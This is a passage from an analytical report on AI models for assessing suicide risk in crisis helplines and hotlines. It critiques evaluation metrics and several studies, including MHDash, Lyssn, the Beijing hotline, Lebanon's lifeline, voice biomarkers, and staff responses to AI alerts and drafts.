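Accuracy = (700 + 200 + 80 + 0) ÷ 1,000 = 98%

The model is 98% accurate but misclassifies all 20 people whose lives are in immediate danger, rating them as far from the correct level as possible. If it had rated them as high risk, its accuracy would still have been 98%, but a service like Open Up would at least have shown a red flag on those conversations. A useful test report therefore gives the result for each level separately and shows which wrong level the missed cases received.

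### Correct order and correct level

Kendall's tau measures how well a model orders conversations by risk. A model can get the order right and still assign the wrong levels. Tau compares every pair of conversations, counts how many pairs the model has in the right order and how many it has reversed, and converts the difference to a number between −1 and 1, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The version used below adjusts for ties.

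A second, hypothetical model rates every conversation in the example one level too high, except crisis conversations, which it rates correctly because crisis is the highest level.

| | Accuracy | Crises found | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates every crisis as low, the rest correctly | 98% | 0 of 20 | 0.92 |
| Rates everyone one level too high | 2% | 20 of 20 | 0.997 |

The second model gets only the 20 crises right, so its accuracy is 2%. But it would order a queue almost perfectly, because all 20 crises would be in the first 100 places, along with the 80 high-risk conversations. As an alarm it would waste a lot of staff time, because four in five of its crisis flags would be false. The 98% model also has a high tau, because most of the pairs that tau compares are made up of low and moderate conversations, so 20 misplaced conversations hardly affect it.

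*MHDash* (Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models and found a similar split. A version of RoBERTa trained on the task ordered the cases best (tau 0.66) and chose the correct risk level in 68% of them, but found none of the severe cases. GPT-4o-mini, given only instructions and five examples, chose the correct level in 28% of cases but found every severe one.

The reported rates imply that the test set contained 8 severe and 23 moderate dialogues. RoBERTa found 21 of the moderate ones, and GPT-4o-mini found 13. RoBERTa may have rated the severe cases as moderate, which would explain why it ranked the dialogues well by risk. If so, a queue based on its ratings would still put those people near the front, but an alarm triggered by a "severe" rating would never go off.

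Zhang and colleagues consider GPT-4o-mini the safer choice for triage, but whether it is depends on how often it wrongly rated a dialogue as severe, which they do not report. A model that rated every dialogue severe would also find all eight severe dialogues. Even RoBERTa's 68% is modest, since 57% of the dialogues belonged to a single level, "not related".

The findings are limited because GPT-4o wrote both sides of all 1,000 dialogues, starting from social media posts. The risk levels seem to come from psychology experts' ratings of the original posts, so a label might no longer fit if GPT-4o turned a desperate post into a dialogue about recovery. Recovery dialogues were among those the models classified worst. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have different weaknesses. Eight severe cases are also too few to rank models with confidence.

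### Showing "not asked" separately from "not present"

A low level can mean that the person denied suicidal thoughts or that nobody asked. Models that work from what people write may treat these cases alike, because neither conversation contains a statement of intent. A 2007 study of US telephone crisis services, cited by Broadbent and colleagues, found no assessment of suicide risk in over half of the calls.

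A counsellor who saw only the risk score from PsyGUARD's screening would not know what the chatbot had left out. If a user writes "I want to kill myself", the set questions cover mood, recent thoughts and past attempts, but not a plan, access to means or timing. In a published example about self-injury, the chatbot asked about self-harm, coping and other ways of dealing with emotions, but never about suicide. GPT-4o still gave a suicide-risk score of 3 out of 5, on the grounds that the user had not clearly expressed suicidal intent.

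Lebanon's lifeline already records unasked and unanswered questions under separate codes. A dashboard could show the same distinction during a conversation. In this invented example, a man has said that he thinks about suicide but has no plan.

| Indicator | Screen that shows only what it detects | Screen that shows what staff know |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | Present | Yes, minute 12 |
| Plan | – | Denied, minute 15 |
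| Access to means | – | Not asked |
| Time frame | – | Asked, no answer |
| Past attempt | – | Not asked |

The first screen suggests that one of the five indicators is present, but three are unknown, so the true number could be between one and four. A supervisor who joins now would see from the second screen which questions to ask next. The times also matter, because someone who denied having a plan at minute 15 may admit to one at minute 40.

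The software should also leave unknowns out of any total, or show the total as a range. If it counts each unknown as "no", conversations in which the counsellor asks fewer questions will get lower scores and look safer.

### Lyssn and Protocall: checking whether the counsellor asked

To show "not asked", software has to recognise the counsellor's questions as well as the caller's answers. Lyssn, a company that analyses recordings of therapy sessions, has built a tool for this with Protocall, a call centre operator. Protocall runs New Mexico's crisis line and takes overflow calls for 988, the US national crisis line. It received about 560,000 calls in a year, and its staff reviewed fewer than 3% of them, according to the health news outlet STAT. Protocall's chief clinical officer, Brad Pendergraft, said that so small a sample made it hard to spot problems or give counsellors useful feedback.

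Lyssn's staff wrote a manual for judging suicide risk assessment and spent six months rating calls on ten aspects of the assessment, such as whether the counsellor had asked about current suicidal thoughts. Raters labelled every statement in 476 calls, or 193,257 statements, about 400 per call. Imel, Pace and colleagues (2024) then trained a language model on some of the calls and tested it on others. Four of the researchers own shares in Lyssn, including Zac Imel, a co-founder who also worked on the SafeUT study.

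In detecting whether any risk assessment took place, the model's agreement with human raters was 98% as high as the raters' agreement with one another. If the raters' agreement score were 0.80, for example, the model's would be 0.78. Lyssn's website advertises the 98% as "accuracy", but it doesn't mean the model was right 98% of the time.

The results for specific questions were lower, and Imel and colleagues report them as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The average was 0.86 for whole calls and 0.66 for single statements. If sensitivity and positive predictive value were both 0.66, the model would miss 34 of every 100 relevant statements, and 34 of every 100 statements it marked would be wrong. Whole calls are easier because a counsellor may ask about a plan three times, and the model needs to recognise the question only once.

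For a supervisor reviewing finished calls, 0.86 may be good enough, since the supervisor can listen to the recording before criticising anyone. A live dashboard would need more care. If the software missed a question, it would show "not asked" and the counsellor might ask again, which is awkward but mostly harmless. If it marked a question as asked when nobody had asked it, the dashboard would hide the omission. Lyssn's tool was not designed for live use. It transcribes and analyses a recording within minutes of upload, then shows counsellors and supervisors the ratings on a summary screen.

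Pendergraft also hoped the software would learn to flag missed opportunities, such as when a caller hinted at sometimes wishing never to wake up and the counsellor didn't ask about it. That is harder than detecting a question, because the software has to recognise when a caller's remark calls for one.

A randomised trial followed. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Use of Voice-Based AI in 988 Crisis Counseling*, all the counsellors first worked for four weeks while the software ran in the background without giving feedback. Half were then to receive its feedback for 12 weeks while the rest continued with Protocall's usual supervision, after which the second group would get the feedback too. The trial was planned for 50 counsellors, but a later copy of its registration, *Voice-Based AI to Scale Evaluation of Crisis Counseling in 988 Rollout*, lists 81 participants and gives the status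 as completed by May 2026. The results do not appear to be public yet.

Lyssn's webinar announcement, *Strengthening Frontline Support*, describes supervisors at another crisis centre, Compass Health Network, already using the software to check all calls against suicide-prevention protocols.

When the results appear, it will matter who rated the counsellors. If Lyssn's own software did, counsellors could have improved their ratings by learning the phrasing it recognises, without learning more about their callers. Independent raters who did not know which counsellors had received feedback would provide a stronger test. Even then, the trial could show that counsellors asked about suicide more often or more skilfully, but not that their callers were safer.

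## Telephone hotlines: comparing models with counsellors' own assessments

Lyssn's software checks whether a counsellor asked about suicide. At the Beijing psychological support hotline, counsellors ask fixed questions and score the answers, so researchers can compare a model's assessment with the counsellor's own score for the same call. The hotline also phones many callers again over the following months to find out what they did later. Counsellors use the Beijing scale routinely, but researchers have tested the models below only on recordings.

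### Adding up a caller's score

The hotline takes 20,000 to 30,000 calls a year from all over China (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*). During a call, the counsellor fills in answers to questions on a screen, and the software saves them and calculates a separate depression score. On the hotline's 12-element scale, a total of 0 to 3 is low risk, 4 to 7 is moderate and 8 to 16 is high (Tong, Yin and colleagues, 2023, *Predictive value of suicidal risk assessment*).

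In this invented example, the caller is a man whose wife left him last week. The published scale does not define the criteria for scoring 1 or 4 points on the first element, so the example uses assumed scores of 1 for suicidal thoughts alone and 4 for a plan.

| Element | Possible points | His answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts and plan | 0, 1 or 4 | Has a plan | 4 |
| Acute life events | 0 or 2 | Wife left last week | 2 |
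| Psychological distress | 0 or 1 | Severe | 1 |
| Hopelessness | 0 or 1 | Hopes she will return | 0 |
| Severe depression | 0 or 1 | No | 0 |
| Long-term troubles | 0 or 1 | No | 0 |
| Severe physical illness | 0 or 1 | No | 0 |
| Fear of being attacked | 0 or 1 | No | 0 |
| History of being abused | 0 or 1 | No | 0 |
| Suicidal acts by relatives or acquaintances | 0 or 1 | No | 0 |
| Misuse of alcohol or drugs | 0 or 1 | Not answered | ? |
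| Past suicide attempt | 0 or 1 | Not answered | ? |

His total is 7, just below the high-risk cut-off, but two items are unanswered and it could be as high as 9. The hotline would still calculate a total with so few blanks, but the published descriptions do not explain how it counts them. If it counts them as zero, he is rated moderate risk only because those two answers are missing, and a single "yes" about a past attempt would make him high-risk.

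The scale gives a lot of weight to background. A caller who denies any suicidal thoughts could still score 12, while one with a plan and no other risk factor scores 4. The hotline also has a second definition of high risk, based on timing. Wu and colleagues count callers as high-risk if they have a plan and will act within 72 hours, attempted suicide in the past two weeks, or are in the middle of an attempt. The caller who scored 4 would meet this definition if he meant to act that night.

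High-risk callers receive an intervention of up to 90 minutes. The counsellor looks for ways to cope with the immediate danger, writes a safety plan with the caller if necessary, and may contact family, friends or the police. Before the call ends, the counsellor and caller agree on dates for follow-up calls, starting the next day.

### Predicting suicidal acts after the call

Song, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used recordings of 1,549 people who called the hotline between 2015 and 2017 and whom the hotline followed for 12 months. Their model took its input from Whisper, a speech-recognition system, and learned to estimate both the caller's answers on the scale and the chance of a later suicidal act. The model scored 71.15 out of 100 on F1, the measure used to test Lyssn's software, compared with 68.75 for the counsellors' scale.

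Neither result is much better than flagging every caller. Half the callers in the test had gone on to a suicidal act, so flagging everyone would give an F1 of 66.7. The model scored about 4.5 points higher, and the scale about 2. Only 8.4% of the hotline's actual callers went on to a suicidal act.

*Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis* studied 1,284 callers from the same hotline and years, testing five audio models and a separate method based on transcripts. For the transcript method, Whisper transcribed each recording, and a small language model on the hospital's own computers summarised the text piece by piece, carrying information forward from one piece to the next. The researchers then removed identifying details, and GPT-4 scored the summaries out of 16 to match the counsellors' scale. The final version averaged the two scores and flagged anyone at 8 or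 above.

The test covered 46 callers, 20 of whom had a later suicidal act. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Method | Later acts flagged | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellors' scale | 9 of 15 | 13 of 22 | 49 |
| Best audio models | 17 of 20 | 12 of 26 | 69 |
| GPT-4, given no examples | 9 of 20 | 1 of 26 | 60 |
| GPT-4, given example cases | 18 of 20 | 10 of 26 | 75 |
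| GPT-4 with examples, averaged with the scale | 13 of 15 | 6 of 22 | 76 |
| Flagging everyone | 20 of 20 | 26 of 26 | 61 |

The results in the two rows that use the scale are consistent with only 37 callers, although the study describes the scale records as complete for all 46. GPT-4 identified one more of the later suicidal acts than the best audio models and raised two fewer false alarms. Its 95% range for F1 is 59 to 87, which includes the score from flagging every caller.

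The scale flagged 60% of the callers who later acted and 59% of those who did not, which is no better than chance. Yet in Song and colleagues' test, the same scale scored 20 points higher on callers from the same hotline and period. Such a large gap between two tests of the same questionnaire suggests that the choice of test callers matters more than the choice of model.

GPT-4's flags would also be wrong far more often in practice than in the test. If 8.4% of callers later carried out suicidal acts, a model with 90% sensitivity and 62% specificity would be correct in about 18% of its flags, compared with 64% in the test. The researchers also say their method is too slow to help during a call.

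The researchers describe four callers in detail. A 24-year-old man with money troubles and a specific plan scored 6 on the scale but 10 from GPT-4, and later engaged in a suicidal act. A 13-year-old girl scored 6 on both and later attempted suicide. A 32-year-old man scored 8 on the scale and 9 from GPT-4, and made no attempt during follow-up. By the study's label his flag was a false alarm, but the researchers call the prediction meaningful because he had expressed a strong wish to die. They were judging him by how much danger he seemed to be in on the day of the call, which is what a counsellor's rating records.

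### Later acts and counsellors' ratings as labels

A counsellor's rating describes how dangerous the situation appeared during the call, and it can be wrong. Whether a suicidal act follows does not depend on the counsellor's opinion, but it is affected by everything that happens after the assessment, including the hotline's help.

Every high-risk caller in Song and colleagues' data received an intervention during the call. Suppose the scale rates 100 callers as high-risk, and 30 of them would attempt suicide within a year without help. If the intervention prevents half of those attempts, researchers will find only 15 at follow-up. The other 85 callers will appear to be false alarms, although 15 of them would have attempted suicide without the intervention.

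A model tested on old recordings is not penalised in this way, because nobody acted on its flags. But it learns from callers who received help, so it estimates who will attempt suicide despite that help. If callers who plan to attempt suicide that night get the most intensive intervention and many recover, the model may learn that such a plan is a weak warning sign.

Some evidence suggests that what happens during a call affects the risk of later suicidal acts. Wu and colleagues followed 1,656 high-risk callers aged 12 to 25. Within a year, 271 had attempted suicide and seven had died by suicide. Callers whose suicidal intent fell during the first call had a 44% lower rate of later suicidal acts. That analysis did not adjust for how strong their intent was at the start, and callers who calm down easily may have been in less danger anyway, so the intervention may explain only part of the difference.

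The models also had more information than counsellors have when they complete the scale, ideally before the intervention. Recordings in the GPT-4 study lasted about an hour on average, and the transcripts included the intervention and the end of the call. The comparison would be fairer if the model received only the first part of the call, or if counsellors gave a second rating at the end.

Follow-up itself leaves gaps. Counsellors learn of attempts by asking the caller, and of deaths from whichever relative answers the telephone. Wu and colleagues could not reach 17% of their original 2,000 callers, and those they lost had more often reported high suicidal intent. The GPT-4 study kept only callers with complete follow-up, so it may have excluded some of the people in most danger. It also gives the follow-up period as 12 months in one place and 90 days in another. In Wu and colleagues' group,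 a quarter of first attempts came after three months, and a 90-day limit would have recorded those callers as safe. (Official guidance on long-term prediction comes up in a later section.)

### Arabic calls in Lebanon

In their September 2026 study of Lebanon's lifeline, Ma and colleagues used counsellors' records as the labels, so their models can at best reproduce the counsellors' judgement. The models predict separately whether each call is "at-risk" (a wish to be dead or non-specific suicidal thoughts) and whether it is "high risk" (a method, some intent or a plan), so a call can be both.

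Because a voice can identify a caller, the recordings never left the lifeline. Software there transcribed the Levantine Arabic and removed names and other identifying details. The researchers received only the text. They translated each transcript into English with a language model, then trained 11 models, some on both languages and some on only one. Of 987 transcripts, 383 had a usable record and translation. The main Arabic result comes from AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, and the main English result comes from Llama, a general-purpose model.

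| Question | Model | Cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk | Arabic | 29 of 39 | 10 of 36 |
| At-risk | English | 30 of 39 | 9 of 36 |
| High risk | Arabic | 12 of 18 | 3 of 42 |
| High risk | English | 16 of 18 | 6 of 42 |

The best models were better at distinguishing high-risk calls than at-risk ones, although high-risk calls were rarer. Ma and colleagues suggest that people state a plan or a method directly, while milder suicidal thoughts sound much like ordinary distress.

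The table changes the model along with the language, so language alone may not explain why more high-risk calls appear to be found in English. The large AceGPT model found 12 of the 18 high-risk calls in both versions, while Llama found 10 in Arabic and 16 in English. Translation may therefore have helped a model that works better in English, without making the calls easier to judge. With only 18 high-risk calls, the difference could also be due to chance, and Ma and colleagues do not claim that either language is better.

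Transcription errors could affect both versions. Callers cry, break off and talk over the counsellor, in a dialect that speech software handles poorly. If the software drops one word, "I don't have pills" becomes "I have pills", and the translation repeats the error in fluent English. Ma and colleagues did not check the transcripts against hand-typed ones, so it is not known how common such errors are. The translation was also malformed or incomplete for 29 of 438 transcripts, and the researchers dropped those calls from both versions. In live use, a service that relied on translation would have lacked a complete text for about one call in 15.

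Counsellors ask the Columbia questions during the call, so the transcript can contain the answers that determined the label. This gave the models an advantage that a counsellor might not notice. A model that detects "yes, I have a plan" repeats information the counsellor has just recorded. That would add little as a second opinion, but it could help identify forms that do not match the conversation. It could also help with missing paperwork, since 442 transcripts had no matching assessment. Ma and colleagues propose uses of this kind, such as reminding a counsellor to complete the assessment or choosing calls for a supervisor to review. They included only calls of five to ten minutes, so the results may not apply to longer ones.

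### Listening to the voice instead of the words

A voice model uses features such as loudness and pitch and ignores what the caller says, so in principle it could detect danger that the caller does not put into words. In *Using Voice Biomarkers to Classify Suicide Risk in Adult Telehealth Callers*, Iyer, Nedeljkovic and Meyer (2022) analysed 281 Australian calls, 77 with imminent risk and 204 with low risk. They cut the speech into 40-millisecond slices and reported that their model classified 99.85% of the 470,032 slices correctly.

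Counting slices makes the test seem larger than it was. The researchers averaged the model's estimates for each caller, and all 700 wrong slices came from one person, so the model was right about 280 of 281 callers.

Recording source can explain a little of the model's accuracy. All 15 calls from Canberra's emergency number were imminent-risk, and the rest of the sample came from a counselling line, so a model could have learned to recognise the emergency line's recordings. But a program that rated those 15 callers as imminent-risk and everyone else as low-risk would be right for only 219 callers, or 78%. It would miss the other 62 people at imminent risk, all of whom the real model identified. The real model's only error was on a caller from the emergency line.

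Sample size does not fully explain the high sensitivity either. The model identified 76 of 77 imminent-risk callers. Allowing for chance, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 93%, which would still be remarkable. The selection of calls probably matters more. The researchers removed 236 moderate-risk calls and kept only those at the two ends of the range, but a hotline has to assess moderate-risk callers too. They controlled for sex but not for age, which also changes the voice.

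Even so, it is hard to see how these features could produce such a result. In an earlier step of the study, they explained only 12% of the variation in risk between stretches of speech. The final model also included a term for each call. If information about the test caller had leaked in through that term, the model's predictions could have depended on which call it was rather than on the caller's risk. The paper describes keeping test callers out of the training data, which should have prevented this. Settling the question would require testing the model on a new set of calls.

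Su, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers*, criticised the Australian study for analysing slices independently and for having no separate test set. They started with 525 suicide-related calls to a hotline in north-west China and kept the 164 with clearly low or clearly high risk. They cut 273 clips by hand, each containing a statement about suicide, from these calls and set aside about a fifth of the calls for testing. Their best model was right 49% of the time with basic voice features and 75% of the time with a more elaborate set.

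The published scores imply a test on 57 clips, 21 of them high-risk. The better model caught 16 of the 21 and raised 9 false alarms, so it classified 43 clips correctly. Calling every clip low-risk would have been correct for 36, or 63%. With only 57 clips, the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 63% to 85%, and the uncertainty is greater than this range suggests because some clips came from the same call.

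Teenagers made up 43% of the high-risk clips and 26% of the low-risk ones, and men were also more common in the high-risk group. A rule that called every teenager high-risk and everyone else low-risk would have been right for 59% of all 273 clips, against 52% for calling them all low-risk. Age alone therefore cannot account for the model's 75%, but it may have contributed. Background noise may also have contributed, because the researchers did not filter the recordings and someone preparing to attempt suicide could be calling from a roof or a roadside.

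Su and colleagues' model could assess statements about suicide only after a person had found them. In a live call, the counsellor would already have heard those words. The researchers see voice analysis as a supplement to other assessment methods and warn against using it alone.

The Australian model missed one caller, who had taken a large amount of sleeping tablets. The reviewing psychologists noted that the caller spoke at a slow-to-normal rate and in a flat-to-neutral manner. The caller also answered every question, as many low-risk callers do.

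## How staff respond to AI suggestions and alerts: three studies

No counsellor in the hotline studies saw a model's output during a call. A model that beats counsellors on recordings may change nothing if they overlook or dismiss its output, and it may do harm if they follow it when it is wrong. Researchers have studied staff working with live AI output at a crisis helpline in India, in neurology clinics in the United States and at an ambulance control centre in Denmark. Only the Indian study involved crisis counsellors, and only the US study involved a suicide-risk score.

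Alert fatigue sets in when staff see so many alerts, or so many false ones, that they stop paying attention to them. Automation bias is the opposite problem, in which staff tend to follow a machine's output when other evidence should change their decision. They may also treat the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong.

### Draft replies at the Vandrevala helpline

The Vandrevala Foundation runs a free, 24-hour helpline on WhatsApp in India. On 8 March 2025 it gave its counsellors a "copilot", an AI tool that drafts replies but does not assign a risk level. The tool writes a draft only when a counsellor asks for one. The draft appears in a separate panel, and the counsellor can send, edit or discard it.

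Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, studied the first seven months of use. They interviewed 20 counsellors, watched counsellors at work in 8 sessions of about half an hour each, and collected 56 survey responses. They also had 94,209 messages from 108 counsellors who used the tool. Akshay Swaminathan, one of the lead researchers, had also led the study of Cerebral's CMD-1.

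Pham and colleagues wanted to examine messages that counsellors had rewritten substantially, so they left out rejected drafts and messages that scored above 0.9 on BLEU, a measure of shared wording on which identical texts score 1. This left 27,778 messages. The other 70.5% is not an acceptance rate, which the researchers do not report, because it includes both rejected drafts and drafts that counsellors sent almost unchanged.

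Of the 56 survey respondents, 55 rated the tool helpful or extremely helpful, and 50 said they were likely to keep using it. But the survey went only to the 69 counsellors who had used the tool for at least a month, so anyone who stopped using it sooner was left out. The helpline's leadership also helped to recruit respondents. The answer scale had three favourable options ("somewhat helpful", "helpful" and "extremely helpful"), two unfavourable ones and no neutral one.

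When counsellors rewrote a draft, they most often removed a question (55% of rewritten messages). They removed expressions of empathy in 33% and added them in 7%, although empathetic phrasing was the benefit survey respondents mentioned most. During the shadowing sessions, some counsellors cut early questions to let the client lead the conversation.

For suicide risk, it matters which questions counsellors delete. In one published example, the counsellor deleted a question about whether anything else about moving house or being single had been difficult. The researchers used a language model to sort the edits, but its categories do not separate such questions from questions about pills or a plan. A counsellor who deletes a safety question because it sounds abrupt leaves an indicator unknown, and the published figures do not show how often that happened.

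Counsellors disagreed about the tool's value in the most serious cases. In open-ended survey answers, 19.6% (11 people) said it helped most in suicide or self-injury cases, while 14.3% (8 people) said it helped least in those cases. Counsellors were more favourable in the interviews, where 12 of the 20 described it as effective in such cases and 4 as ineffective.

Opinions also varied with experience. The survey asked counsellors whether the tool allowed them to ensure clients' physical safety:

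| Counselling experience | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 9 of 20 (45.0%) |
| 6 to 12 months | 11 of 13 (84.6%) |
| 1 to 3 years | 12 of 16 (75.0%) |
| Over 3 years | 6 of 7 (85.7%) |

The contrast between 45% and 85.7% is based on only 27 people, and chance could plausibly explain it. The difference between the newest counsellors, of whom 9 of 20 agreed, and everyone else, of whom 29 of 36 agreed, is more convincing, but the researchers compared the experience groups on eleven questions, which makes one large gap less surprising. Only four of the 56 respondents disagreed with the statement, so at least seven of the eleven newcomers who did not agree must have been neutral.

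Experienced counsellors may be better at spotting a poor draft, which would make the tool safer for them to use. Workload could also explain the difference, and the survey results do not separate it from experience. One interviewee with more than three years' experience, who often has up to three clients at once, valued the tool's suggestions for extra safety checks. A newcomer who takes one client at a time preferred to concentrate on a high-risk client and write the reply without waiting for a draft.

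The same newcomer said the tool had once picked up on a husband's absence, which changed the counsellor's whole view of the case. In all, 14 of the 20 interviewees described it catching something they had missed. The tool can do this only after a counsellor asks for a draft, so it may not help someone who feels confident and has overlooked a warning sign.

Seventeen interviewees described using the tool when they were overloaded, which is when they would have the least time to check a draft. Some counsellors complained that drafts moved on to coping strategies too soon. An overloaded counsellor who sent such a draft might leave the subject of suicide before asking about a plan. That would be automation bias, but the study could not measure it because nobody judged whether the drafts counsellors sent were appropriate. A direct test could use invented clients, put known errors into some of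 the drafts and count how many of those drafts counsellors sent.

Pham and colleagues share the concern that approving complete drafts may make counsellors efficient but less engaged. They suggest offering smaller prompts, such as a safety flag or an empathetic phrase. Eleven interviewees worried about losing their skills, including one who expected to need them on telephone calls.

Fourteen interviewees had used the tool less after clients asked whether they were talking to an AI. Clients had such doubts even when counsellors were writing their own messages. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (*Are you an AI?*, 2026) found these doubts in 1,157 of 75,777 conversations (1.5%) at the same helpline, all reportedly conducted without AI. The share reached 2.6% in March 2025, but the copilot went live on 8 March, and the researchers do not explain how they excluded copilot conversations from that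 month's figure.

Their counts imply that suicide was a concern in 28% of conversations where the client was suspicious, compared with 16% of all conversations. Most counsellors reassured these clients, often by saying they were human, and 55% of those they reassured became less suspicious. A counsellor who is sending AI drafts cannot honestly give the same simple answer, which is a practical reason to avoid the tool with a suicidal client who wants to know that a person is there.

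The study did not measure whether clients were safer or received better counselling. Pham and colleagues write that the copilot improved counselling quality on 23 measures in earlier work at the helpline. They cite no publication for this and give no sample size, effect size or list of measures, so the claim is weak evidence.

*Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system* (Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a different kind of suggestion at the Dutch service 113 Suicide Prevention. One group of counsellors had a tool that searched earlier successful chats and displayed the five situations most similar to the current one. The tool had no significant effect on the counsellors' confidence in their own ability (self-efficacy). They used it often in long conversations, and Salmi and colleagues suggest that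 counsellors may want such help when a conversation is complex or difficult.

### Pop-ups and icons in neurology clinics

An alert can reach staff who have not asked for help. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared alerts that interrupted clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee with information they could easily ignore.

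The trial took place in neurology clinics, which do not ask every patient about suicide risk, although some patients, such as people with Huntington's disease, have a raised risk. When a patient checked in, a model estimated the probability of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days from diagnoses, medication, past visits and demographic details. It used nothing the patient said that day. According to Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues (2022), in *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, the developers trained the model on 3,250 cases of attempted suicide and 12,695 patients with no past attempt. The hospital began running the model in the background, without alerts, in 2019.

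If the estimate was 2% or higher, the records system randomly chose one of two displays. In one group of visits, a pop-up window interrupted the clinician and an icon appeared in the patient's summary panel. In the other group, only the icon appeared, with the words "elevated suicide risk score", and the clinician had to hover over it to open the same window. From the window, the clinician could choose to assess the patient with the Columbia scale or by another method.

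Over six months, 596 of 7,732 visits (8%) reached the threshold. They involved 561 patients and 71 clinicians. The researchers also searched the notes of comparable visits from a year earlier, before the alerts existed.

| | Pop-up and icon | Icon only | Year before, no alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | – |
| Notes contained an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

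The rate of choosing an assessment was about 11 times higher with the pop-up. Walsh and colleagues describe it as 18 times higher, but that figure is an odds ratio (17.7).

Clinicians in the pop-up group decided to assess 121 times, but 58 of those decisions left no assessment in the notes. Some clinicians may have asked about suicide without writing it down, and others may never have asked, since clicking is easier than having that conversation. In the icon group, 11 of the 12 decisions led to a recorded assessment, probably because clinicians who went looking for the alert already intended to act on it.

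The icon group's 4% is puzzling because it is half the previous year's rate. All 74 assessments recorded in the trial came from visits in which the clinician had first chosen to assess through the alert. At the previous year's rate, about 36 of the other 463 visits should also have included an assessment. Clinicians may have stopped assessing patients unless the alert prompted them, which would be a form of automation bias. Or the researchers may have counted only assessments that followed a click, in which case the true rates in both groups were higher.

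The records show no suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or psychiatric admissions in the 30 days after any of the 596 visits. The model's average estimate was just over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts among 561 patients. Hospital records miss some attempts, but a difference this large suggests that the estimates were much too high for these clinics. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to show whether the alerts prevented attempts.

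The researchers also warn about alert fatigue, though their trial hardly tested it. The 71 clinicians saw 289 pop-ups in six months, or about four each. Even at that rate, they chose not to do an assessment after 58% of the pop-ups. They left 40 written comments and called an alert inappropriate for the patient in only four. The published results do not show whether clinicians responded less over time.

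The pop-up's success may not carry over to a crisis line. A neurologist may need a reminder because the visit is about something else, while a crisis counsellor already has suicide in mind and may have asked about it before the alert appears. A pop-up during a chat would also interrupt a counsellor who is writing to a person in danger. The icon's failure seems more likely to carry over, since a counsellor with three chats open has little time to find a small symbol and hover over it.

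### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Emergency dispatchers, like crisis counsellors, have to make decisions while somebody is talking to them. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen but did not block other work. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics. They could ignore the alert, and if they accepted it they were to send an ambulance and a doctor at once. (Formal rules for overriding a score come up with Allegheny County.)

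Between September 2018 and December 2019, the software flagged a possible cardiac arrest in 5,242 eligible calls. The researchers randomly chose whether to show or hide the alert for each call. They then checked a national register and kept only the calls in which an arrest had occurred. After further exclusions, such as calls in which someone had already started cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), 654 calls remained.

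| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Allowing for chance, the alert could have changed recognition by anything from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 7.

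The timing suggests dispatchers mostly relied on the call itself. When they could see the alert, they recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared. When the alert was hidden, they did so 22 seconds after it would have appeared. In 22 calls, they never recognised the arrest even though a correct alert was on the screen.

The alerts had little room to improve dispatchers' recognition of arrests. Blomberg and colleagues had designed the trial to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, the gap they had found between the software and dispatchers in an earlier study. But dispatchers who saw no alert recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the software flagged, so even acting on every alert would have added only 9.5 points. Across all calls, including those the software did not flag, dispatchers recognised 77.5% of arrests and the software 85.0%.

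Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and regret not giving them more training. They also recommend making the alerts more accurate, which may matter more than training. Only 17.8% of the software's alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own judgements that a patient was in cardiac arrest. The whole centre saw only about five alerts a day, so any fatigue is more likely to come from false alerts than from the number of alerts. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software did not explain its predictions, which left dispatchers with no easy way to tell a correct alert from a false one.

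If dispatchers had followed every alert, shown or hidden, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and made 1,519 more emergency dispatches, about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. The ambulance service's dispatches would have risen by 2.7%. The extra dispatches may be worthwhile for cardiac arrest, where a short delay can be fatal. In a crisis service, the same ratio could mean 28 unnecessary active rescues for each additional person recognised as being in danger.

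Automation bias could have affected calls that the comparison left out. Some dispatchers may have sent an ambulance because of a false alert, but the researchers excluded those calls. They could have checked whether dispatchers sent a full emergency response to false alerts more often when the alert was visible, but they report only a combined figure for the two groups. The software also missed 15% of arrests. Dispatchers might have recognised fewer of these if they had come to treat the absence of an alert as reassuring, but the trial had no separate group working without the software to compare them with.

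Dispatchers are better placed than crisis counsellors to learn when to trust an alert. An ambulance crew soon finds out whether the patient's heart has stopped, so a control centre can tell its staff which alerts were right. A counsellor who dismisses a suicide-risk flag may never learn what happened to the person.

### Choosing when to interrupt a counsellor

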